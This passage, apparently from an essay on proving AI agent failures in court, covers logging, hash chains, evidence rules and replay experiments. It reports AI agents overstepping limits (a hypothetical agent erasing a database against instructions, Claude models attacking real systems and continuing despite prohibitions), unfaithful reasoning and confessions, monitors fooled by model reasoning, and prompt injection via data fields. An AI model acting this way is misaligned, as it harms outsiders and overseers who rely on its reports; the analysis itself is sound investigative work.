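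The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, rather than any of these faults. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Federal law generally bars the NTSB's reports from civil suits for damages, so a claimant has to prove the same facts from the underlying data.

### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

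On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot combined automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. On that road the cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

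In their lawsuit against Tesla, Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the collision snapshot, data showing what the car had detected just before the crash. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash, received confirmation, and marked its copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's Autopilot and media computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician gave him a thumb drive of data and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

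For years Tesla said it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered both computers from the Highway Patrol, and Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot computer to check its contents. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected strongly because starting the computer could trigger software updates and destroy the data. The two sides eventually agreed on how he could access it. That October he opened a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the computer's storage, and within minutes found the data, which had been marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

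Tesla then said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. This is hard to reconcile with testimony from one of its Autopilot engineers that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for recovering it.

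### What the snapshot proved

The hacker used the data to make an annotated video, which the jury saw. In one frame the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away, and in a later frame a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The car plans a path straight through the Tahoe. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) adds that the car had detected a stop sign and the edge of the road. The car gave McGee no audible warning and never applied the emergency brakes, although the warning and braking systems could both work at up to 90 miles per hour.

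At 62 miles per hour a car covers about 91 feet a second, so those two frames fall roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. A car braking as hard as it can from that speed needs about 130 to 160 feet to stop. Automatic braking might just have prevented the crash if it had started at the first frame, but by the second it could only have made the crash less severe. A warning would have helped less, because a driver reaching for the floor would have had to look up and understand what he saw before braking. Tesla's lawyer concluded from the same video that McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about eleven seconds.

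The data could not show why the car neither warned nor braked. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off emergency braking. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash, and the car did not record why. Even the undisputed facts are not entirely consistent. According to one, a visual alert accompanied this shutdown, but according to another, McGee received no alerts in the last 66 seconds before the crash. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert on the safety of autonomous systems, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently. The plaintiffs themselves called the relationship between the systems "opaque" in their brief.

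### The defects the plaintiffs argued

The plaintiffs got to trial without settling that question. Tesla argued that Cummings did not know enough about how the systems interacted to call them defective. Judge Bloom ruled in June 2025 that Cummings did not need that knowledge. Under Florida's consumer expectations test, an expert only had to explain reliably how the car had fallen short. The plaintiffs did not have to offer a safer alternative design either.

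Alan Moore, their forensic engineer, came closest to explaining why neither the warning nor the brakes triggered. He wrote that the causes probably included the Tahoe's angle, the lighting, visual noise and the car's speed. The judge treated this as immaterial because Moore's complaint was that Tesla had designed the system that way.

The judge admitted three of Moore's five opinions. She excluded his opinions that Tesla gave new owners too little training and that selling beta software was risky, because he hadn't explained what the owners should have learned or what "beta" meant at Tesla. She admitted all four of Cummings's challenged opinions. She also admitted most of the crash tests by Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, who had driven other makers' 2019 cars at a parked vehicle at night. She excluded his daytime tests at 25 miles per hour because they were too unlike the crash.

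In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) lists the three design defects that the plaintiffs argued to the jury:

- Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, because Tesla had not restricted it by location.
- It judged whether drivers were paying attention by their hands on the wheel.
- It braked automatically only for objects in the car's lane.

Only the third depends much on the snapshot, and even there the plaintiffs were criticising a design limit that Tesla admitted. For the first, they could use the owner's manual, which said automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads. They could also point out that General Motors already restricted its own system by location.

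According to the car's log, McGee had lost Autopilot 23 times in three months for inattention, a penalty called a strikeout. Each strikeout lasted only until the end of the drive, and he typically pulled over and restarted the system within about two and a half minutes. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash. Moore concluded that a one-week suspension would either have disabled Autopilot that day or made McGee more careful. Tesla objected that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off. The judge found this objection persuasive but left the question to the jury, and noted that Tesla had since adopted such a suspension.

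This is weaker evidence of causation than the size of the verdict suggests. Cummings accepted that it was speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. The log is excellent evidence that he was often inattentive while using Autopilot, but it contains little about how he drove without it, because Autopilot was on for at least 84 percent of his driving time.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first such case with a third-party victim. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla.

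Tesla partly blames the verdict on the fight over the snapshot, which it calls a "sideshow". It complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers told jurors its handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt", and that the jury put Angulo's damages at $70 million when the plaintiffs had asked for $54 million. This is Tesla's account, but the award would plausibly have been smaller if Tesla had produced the snapshot in 2019.

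Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The appeal was pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla and asking the court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to a Chinese news report (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026).

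In Florida, the firm in the deletion case could likewise base its argument about a missing confirmation step on consumer expectations. A court following *Soule* would probably apply the risk-benefit test instead.

### A log for a language-model agent

An agent's log has to record text, rather than the speeds, positions and classifications in a car's log, because the model receives text and acts by writing it. The following fields would be enough to reconstruct most incidents.

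| Field | What to record | Use in the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Session number, step number and time from a synchronised clock | Lining up the three companies' records |
| Identity | The account, its permissions and the credential each command used | Excluding an employee or another program |
| Version | A fingerprint of the weights, and the versions of the serving and agent software | Finding the right model to test |
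| Full input | Everything the model received at each step, after all formatting and shortening | Checking that "delete nothing" reached the model |
| Settings | Sampling settings and the random seed, the number that starts the random choices | Repeating the run |
| Full output | Written reasoning, messages and commands, exactly as produced | Proving that the model wrote the command |
| Safeguards | Each permission check or request for confirmation, its result and who answered | Finding out whether someone approved the deletion |
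| Execution | The command as sent, its target and the reply | Detecting changes made after the model's output |
| Effects | Number of records before and after, and the state of the backups | Proving the loss |
| Faults | Errors, restarts and entries the logging system failed to write | Judging how complete the log is |

The full input is the field most worth arguing over. Suppose the logs in the deletion case contain these four entries, all invented:

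1. 14:02:07. The firm's instruction arrives: find duplicates and delete nothing.
2. 14:31:40. The agent software shortens the conversation, which has grown too long for the model.
3. 14:31:52. The model receives the shortened text and issues a command that erases the customer table.
4. 14:31:53. The database carries out the command.

If the text in the third entry still contains "delete nothing", the model had the instruction and issued the command anyway. If the shortened version left it out, the evidence points to a fault in the supplier's agent software. A log that kept only the first message and the final command would be identical in both cases.

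The log must also include text the agent read while working. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text, such as emails and database records. It cites a benchmark in which planted instructions succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent based on the older GPT-4 model. If someone had typed an instruction to delete the table into a customer's address field, the agent might have obeyed it. The developer could then argue that an attacker was responsible, and the firm could argue that the model should have ignored the instruction in the address field. Either argument would require a record of what the database returned.

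Before a conversation reaches a model, software adds markers, invisible to the user, that show whose turn it is. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) studied how small models describe themselves and found that leaving out these markers changed the answers more than any rewording of the question did. A log of only the visible conversation may therefore not be enough to repeat a run.

No single company would normally hold all ten fields. The developer has the version and settings, the supplier has the full input and the safeguards, and the firm's database has its own record of commands. This split is inconvenient, but it lets the firm compare three records made by companies with different interests.

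### Hashes, chains and timestamps

The developer and the supplier could each alter their own logs. Engineers can make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number called a hash. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash, so two parties can compare hashes to check that they have identical copies.

To protect a sequence of entries, the system includes each entry's predecessor in the calculation:

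*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. For a toy version, turn three entries into the numbers 412, 175 and 638. Start from 0, and at each step multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry and keep the last three digits. The hashes are 412, 059 and 051. If someone later changes the second entry from 175 to 176, the last two hashes become 060 and 058, and anyone who kept the original 051 can detect the change.

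The toy version is easy to defeat, because changing the third entry to 631 brings the final hash back to 051. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a good hash function such as SHA-256.

A company that controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recalculate every hash after it. To make such changes detectable, it can regularly send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the log. The signature proves that the log existed in that form by that time, so a version rewritten afterwards will not match. Entries can still be altered undetected until the next timestamp, so hourly timestamps are much better than monthly ones.

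These methods show only that nobody has changed the log since a certain time, not that the log was complete. A hash cannot cover an event that the system never recorded, and a company could keep a second log that it never discloses. Step numbers help to reveal gaps, but only if the system assigns them before an entry can go missing. Similarly, a hash could have confirmed that the recovered copy of Tesla's snapshot was genuine, but it could not have made Tesla produce the snapshot five years earlier.

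A tamper-evident log does not show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the agent software wrongly labelled the live database as a test copy, the log would preserve the wrong label. It would also have preserved Horizon's false shortfalls in post office accounts. The best check is an independent record, such as the database's own log or a backup with a known number of customers.

### Authenticating the log in court

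Before a jury sees the log, the firm must authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what its proponent claims. This threshold is low, and for computer records a witness can meet it by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result.

Since 2017, two rules have allowed a written certificate from a qualified person to replace that witness. Rule 902(13) covers records, such as the developer's inference log, that were generated by an electronic process that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, such as a forensic copy like the one in *Benavides*, and the party usually proves the copy by showing that its hash matches the original's. The party using either rule must give its opponent reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

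In the deletion case, the developer would struggle to deny that logs from its own files are its logs. The supplier is not a party, so the firm would need a certificate or testimony from one of the supplier's engineers to authenticate the supplier's logs.

Authentication establishes only that the log is what the firm says it is, so the developer can still argue that it is incomplete, wrong or irrelevant. Courts generally do not treat a machine's automatic output as hearsay, because the federal rules limit hearsay to statements by people. The firm's instruction is a person's statement, but the firm would offer it to prove that it gave the instruction, so it would not be hearsay either.

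### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

American law has no general requirement for AI developers to keep logs like these. The European Union's AI Act requires some logging for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement.

- Article 12 requires the system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor its operation.
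- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months.
- Article 26 places the same minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duties would probably not cover the deletion case, because removing duplicate customer records is not on the high-risk list.

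The logging requirements are also less demanding than the table of fields above. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other systems, it states only the purposes of logging, and a provider could argue that it met them without saving a model's full input. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have been drafting a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which could give engineers and courts more definite guidance.

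The six-month minimum is short compared with the time people can take to sue. The Benavides family sued almost exactly two years after the crash. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them long before then, unless someone had told it to expect a claim.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models produce written reasoning before they answer or act, and a log that includes it can look like a record of motive. If the reasoning in the deletion case reads, "These tables look like test data, so it is safe to remove them," a jury would naturally take this as the reason for the command.

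The reasoning a model writes before a command might explain the command, because the model produces the command from text that includes that reasoning. But things the reasoning never mentions can also influence the command.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently affected it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 percent.

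METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a follow-up the same year. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* used harder hints, which models could not exploit without working through them in writing, and found that the written reasoning nearly always revealed their use. Written reasoning therefore seems to be better evidence about long calculations than about quick decisions. Unfortunately for the firm, a model can produce a one-line deletion command without much working, so reasoning that never mentions the prohibition doesn't show that the prohibition had no effect.

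The model's written reasoning is safer to rely on where the firm can check it against the rest of the log. If the reasoning quotes "delete nothing", the instruction almost certainly reached the model. If it calls the live database a test copy, an investigator can look for the source of that label in the input. An explanation with no source in the input is only a hypothesis, which experts can test by changing the relevant text and rerunning the model. They should also check whether the log contains the full reasoning, since some developers show customers only a summary, which a second model may have written.

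### When a model explains itself afterwards

An explanation given after the act, such as the PocketOS agent's confession, is weaker evidence because it cannot have influenced the act. According to Syed and colleagues, one way agents fail to be transparent is by stating reasoning that does not reflect their actual computation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the explanation sounded sensible, but it did not describe the calculation the researchers had found.

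Šekrst proposes that a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it reports only if it meets two conditions. The reference condition requires the statement to be about the machine producing it. The causation condition requires the statement to be connected to the state it describes, just as a person's report of rain is evidence of rain because the rain helped cause the report. Otherwise, the statement is mainly evidence of where its words came from.

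The paper applies these conditions to statements about consciousness, using two families of small models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example conversations that developers added later. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters (weights), and Šekrst did not ask them to explain their actions, so the results do not show how far a current agent's account of a deletion can be trusted. The two conditions are still useful for examining such an account.

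Under the reference condition, the confession "I ignored the instruction" might describe this model's earlier processing, or it might be what an apologetic assistant would be expected to write after reading the transcript. The session may also have switched to a different version of the model by then. As for causation, the model reprocesses the earlier text when someone questions it in the same conversation, so some of the original internal states may recur and influence its answer. The answer could therefore be an accurate report, but someone would have to show that it depends on those states.

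In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested for this kind of dependence by inserting the pattern for a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the concept about 20 percent of the time under the most favourable settings. So a self-report can depend on an internal state, but at that rate it would be a poor basis for a finding about a particular deletion.

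The developer's experts could test the confession more easily. They could give the model a transcript in which the command is harmless, tell it that it has erased a database, and ask why. If it confesses just as fluently, the original confession has almost no value as evidence of what happened inside the model. A judge could also exclude the confession if the risk of it misleading jurors substantially outweighed its value as evidence. The firm would lose little, because the log already proves what the model received and what command it issued.

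## Re-running the incident to measure the failure and its causes

A log records a single run. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a harmful action alone does not establish why a model took it, and researchers who have looked further into worrying behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations. Unlike car crash investigators, who can only reason backwards from the wreckage, investigators of a language model can rerun the same weights in the same situation to measure how often the failure recurs and find out what makes it more or less likely.

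### The procedure

In the deletion case, the firm's experts would work through four steps:

1. Restore the logged state. Load the same weights, serving software and settings, give the model the exact input from the log, and connect it to a copy of the database.
2. Replay that state many times without changing anything, and count the deletions.
3. Change one thing at a time, such as the position of the words "delete nothing", and count again.
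4. Put a feasible alternative model into the same state and compare the two counts.

Before they start, the experts should write down what counts as a deletion and how many runs they will do. Otherwise the developer can accuse them of stopping when the results suited them. They should also count deletions by checking the database copy rather than by having a second model grade the transcripts, because a grading model makes mistakes too.

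The result depends on where the replays start. In the invented log, the firm's instruction arrives at 14:02 and the deletion command follows at 14:31. Replays from 14:02 cover the whole job, so they are better for estimating how risky the product is, but many will take a different course and never reach the situation in which the model erased the table. Replays from just before the command keep the agent's earlier steps, including any mistakes, and measure only that one decision, so they are more relevant to what caused this deletion.

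Re-running an incident requires access to the model. The Decoder reports that the evaluation group METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

The most obvious cause of variation between runs is sampling, the random choice of each text fragment. Engineers can remove this source of variation by always taking the most probable fragment or by fixing the random seed. *CoRun* (2026) notes that the same prompt can still produce different text even then.

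The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A model's calculation contains billions of additions. When two fragments are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and everything after that fragment may then differ too.

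The order in which a chip adds numbers can change between two identical requests, mainly because a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order. The text one customer receives can therefore depend on how busy the service was. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to work published in 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Different chips and software versions can also add in different orders.

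The calculations proposed by He's group give each request the same result whatever else is in the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that systems built this way have produced outputs identical to the last bit across repeated runs. These systems are slow, and *CoRun* measured a loss of up to 74 percent of a server's output and proposes a cheaper method based on scheduling. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the output of a server handling eleven requests by 56 percent, because all eleven had to use the slower calculations. *Vosti* (2026) adds that results can still differ between runs if the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results gives the calculations different inputs.

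An investigator can run replays in a repeatable mode so that the developer's experts get exactly the same results. This mode is slower, but speed matters little in an investigation. The original session, however, probably ran in the ordinary mode, batched with other requests that nobody recorded. Repeatable replays therefore do not recreate that run, and the experts have to estimate how often the failure occurs.

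For the same reason, a replay can be useful even when the system is not identical.

| What differs from the incident | What the replay can still support |
|---|---|
| Only the random numbers or the batch | The failure rate in the logged situation |
| The type of chip | The same rate, if tests on both chips give similar results |
| Simulated replies from tools | The model's next decision, and later ones only as far as the simulation is realistic |
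| The system prompt or agent software | How another configuration behaves |
| The weights | How another model behaves, which is useful only as a comparison |

A server fault is the exception to the first two rows. One of the bugs described in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem affected only some servers, so a replay on an unaffected server would have missed it. If the shipped model never deletes anything in thousands of faithful replays, the experts should suspect the machines that handled the original session.

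### Anthropic's diagnosis in July

The most detailed public example of this procedure comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. In it, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

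Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' mistaken belief that real systems were part of the exercise. It wrote that the incidents were therefore "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Anthropic considered it a hopeful sign that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped once it recognised that a target was real.

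Anthropic first revised its count of incidents. It had used AI agents to search 141,006 test runs, but the search missed a set of transcripts. The company found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A claimant who asks a developer for all similar failures should therefore also ask how the developer searched for them.

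By 31 August, Anthropic still blamed operational security but had added two faults in the models' behaviour: they reasoned towards convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It said it was re-running the models with targeted changes to find out more.

### What the replays showed in September

Anthropic published those results in September. The case that most worried the company involved Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. If that belief explained the behaviour, evidence that the surroundings were real should have changed what the model did.

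The researchers went back to the point just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of runs with or without these signs. Its stated doubts therefore made little difference to its actions. Only a flat statement that the host was on the public internet stopped all runs from continuing by the original route, although 22 percent then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

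Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that it openly described as real. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model touched the company's site (69 percent of runs before, 67 percent after). A notice that access was forbidden reduced the figure to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. For this model, the cause was its judgment of what was permitted. Nobody could have distinguished that from a mistake about whether the company was real by reading the original log.

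The replays also showed that the single hopeful run Anthropic had reported in July, in which the internal model backed off after recognising a real company, was unusual. When the researchers re-ran the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs.

The same experiment shows why replays need a control. The model backed off every time when a sentence inserted into its reasoning called the situation real, never when the sentence called it simulated, and 14 percent of the time when the sentence was neutral. Some of the effect of any edit may come from the interruption itself, so the fair comparison for an edited run is a run with an irrelevant edit.

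The test most relevant to the deletion case involved a reminder about which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had received, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. Without a reminder it never stopped. An agent that received "delete nothing" half an hour and many steps before it ran its command might have a similar weakness, though the firm would have to test its own model.

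Anthropic conceded that in July it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs, because its only evidence was the model's own statements. One of its monitoring systems also relied too heavily on what a model said. The system flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when the researchers removed the reasoning.

Anthropic was investigating its own product, but a government body reached similar conclusions about a separate incident. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, and the model targeted a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes resuming that session from a summary of the model's earlier work, with added clarifications that the maintainer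 was a real outsider. The researchers tried nine different numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, and ran 25 samples with each. Mythos 5 continued in every sample, although when asked separately it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person. When the summary also contained an explicit order not to attack, the model still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

With so few runs, that last figure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. The original summary had also described real people with words such as "persona", which the researchers replaced with neutral wording in all their experiments. This was a sensible way to test whether the model would respond to accurate information, but it means the results do not estimate how often the model would have attacked after reading the original summary.

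### What the 82 percent measures

Anthropic built new simulated security exercises whose only solutions were out of bounds, and ran Mythos 5 through 150 of them. The model took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. A run counted as severely harmful if the model took at least one of several actions, including faking an identity and deceiving a person. Because the exercises did not recreate the original incident, the 82 percent figure is not the chance that Mythos 5 would repeat it.

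Another AI model, acting as an auditor, controlled the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic warns that this probably raised the rates, and does not know how often such conditions occur in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the tested model had also written, correctly this time, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Chance alone could shift the 82 percent figure by six or seven points either way, but the choice of exercises affects it far more.

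In AISI's own set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if the model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent, or one run in 300. Mythos 5 was therefore about 200 times as likely to fail as Mythos 5.1 by AISI's measure, compared with about 2.5 times by Anthropic's. Both ratios are valid, but an expert who quotes either one has to explain what the experiment counted as a failure.

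### A thousand replays of the deletion

Suppose the firm's experts have restored the logged state and confirmed that "delete nothing" reached the model. They replay it 1,000 times under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| Change to the logged state | Deletions in 1,000 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 180 |
| A neutral sentence added | 177 |
| The database labelled as live customer data | 172 |
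| "Delete nothing" repeated just before the model's turn | 40 |

Two counts near 180 can easily differ by 30 through chance, so the first three results are indistinguishable. The model was evidently not confused about which database it was using. It deleted far less often when the prohibition was recent, which suggests that it gives too little weight to older instructions. The developer could reply that the supplier's agent software should have repeated the instruction. The table doesn't settle that argument or identify the mechanism. Finding the mechanism would require experiments on the model's activations.

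Next, the experts test a feasible alternative, a version of the model that the developer could have released at the time. Starting from the same unedited state, this version deletes the table 45 times in 1,000 runs.

The shipped model's failure rate, *p*₁, is 0.18, and the alternative's, *p*₀, is 0.045. Their ratio, the relative risk, is 4.0. The usual 95 percent interval comes from the logarithm of that ratio:

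ln 4 ± 1.96 × √(1/180 − 1/1000 + 1/45 − 1/1000) = 1.386 ± 0.315.

Converted back to a ratio, the interval runs from about 2.9 to 5.5. If the experts repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio.

This is good evidence of a tendency, and of a safer alternative design if the alternative was also affordable and useful. The rarer a failure is, the more replays it takes to measure. If an alternative deleted nothing in 1,000 runs, its true deletion rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

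### The probability that the defect was necessary

The firm also has to show that its own loss would not have happened without the defect. Statisticians call the chance of this the probability of necessity. Here, it is the probability that the alternative would not have deleted the table, given that the shipped model did.

Imagine running both models through the same 1,000 occasions. The shipped model deletes on 180 of them and the alternative on 45. At most, all 45 of the alternative's deletions fall on occasions when the shipped model also deletes. That leaves at least 135 of the 180 deletions that the alternative would have avoided, so the probability of necessity is at least

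(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.18 − 0.045) / 0.18 = 0.75.

It could be as high as 1 if the two models never delete on the same occasion. It equals 0.75 only if the alternative model never deletes when the shipped model would not. Applying the formula to the ends of the interval for the relative risk gives a range of about 0.66 to 0.82 for the lower bound.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

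- The replays reproduce the situation in which the deletion happened, and both models face the same one.
- The runs are independent of one another.
- The alternative differs from the shipped model only in the alleged defect. If it differs in other ways, the figure describes the effect of the whole package.

The experts choose which model goes into each run. This largely avoids a problem in medical studies, where people exposed to a chemical may differ from unexposed people in other ways that also affect their health.

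### Doubled risk in toxic-exposure cases

American courts have used the same arithmetic in chemical and drug cases. A relative risk of 2 gives a lower bound of 0.5, so by this reasoning, an exposure that more than doubles the risk of an illness more likely than not caused a particular person's case. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court required the families to show that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin more than doubled the likelihood of birth defects. The Supreme Court of Texas adopted a similar benchmark in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), another Bendectin case, but said it was not a litmus test. New Jersey's highest court had declined to require a doubling in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), an asbestos case, and treated relative risk as one piece of evidence among others.

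The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins criticised the rule because the formula gives only a minimum. A substance might cause some cases and prevent others, or bring forward illnesses that would have occurred anyway, and the ratio would then understate how many people it harmed. This criticism helps plaintiffs, because it means that a relative risk below 2 does not rule out that the exposure probably caused the illness. Others object that a group average is weak evidence about one person, who may have had an unusually high or low risk from other causes, and that a verdict should not rest on statistics alone.

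The deletion figures hold up fairly well against these objections. Even the low end of the interval is above 2, and the replays start from the firm's own session instead of an average across customers. The firm also has a log of the deletion itself. A relative risk of 1.5 would be much harder to use, and the firm would need other evidence to prove causation even if it were right.

### Asking what this run would have done

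Replays estimate what would usually have happened, but a judge may prefer to know what would have happened in this incident, with the random numbers the model actually used. If the log contains the random seed, an expert can try to find out by running the alternative scenario with those same numbers.

Suppose the decision is a single step with three options. The shipped model reports the duplicates with probability 0.50, deletes the table with probability 0.18 and asks for guidance with probability 0.32. For the alternative, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.045 and 0.255. A common sampling method lays the options end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number and picks the option where that number falls.

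If the software lists the options in that order, the shipped model deletes when the number falls between 0.50 and 0.68, and the alternative deletes when it falls between 0.70 and 0.745. These ranges do not overlap, so the alternative would have avoided all of the shipped model's deletions. If the software lists deletion first, the ranges are 0 to 0.18 and 0 to 0.045, and a quarter of the shipped model's deletions would have happened anyway. In that case, a logged number of 0.03 would show that the deletion would have happened even without the shipped model's defect, while 0.10 would show that it would not have.

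Both versions of the software give each option the same probability, so an expert could not tell them apart with any number of ordinary replays. The answer about this run depends on the order of a list, and nobody chose that order with safety in mind. Another popular method adds a separate random amount to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the largest total. With these figures, it gives a quarter whatever the order. If the log has no seed, the expert must also infer which random numbers could have produced the logged text, which again depends on the assumed method. In a long session, once the two models write different text, the same random number also no longer applies to the same choice.

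An expert can fairly present such a run as an illustration if they state the sampling method. The bound of 0.75 is safer because it holds under every sampling method.

### How the comparison can go wrong

A narrow interval accounts only for chance. If an expert replays the wrong situation, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct that error.

The prompts may be unrepresentative, and experts who write their own can push the measured rate up or down. The 18 percent applies to the firm's logged state. If only one job in 500 reaches a state like it, the rate from this source across all jobs is about 1 in 2,800. The 18 percent is relevant to what caused this deletion, and the 1 in 2,800 to how dangerous the product is in general.

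Counting related failures as if they were independent can also overstate a model's failure rate. In its tests, UK AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 runs across several models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly during one sustained line of activity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), that model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent. Dividing the 17 actions by 43 runs would instead give 40 percent.

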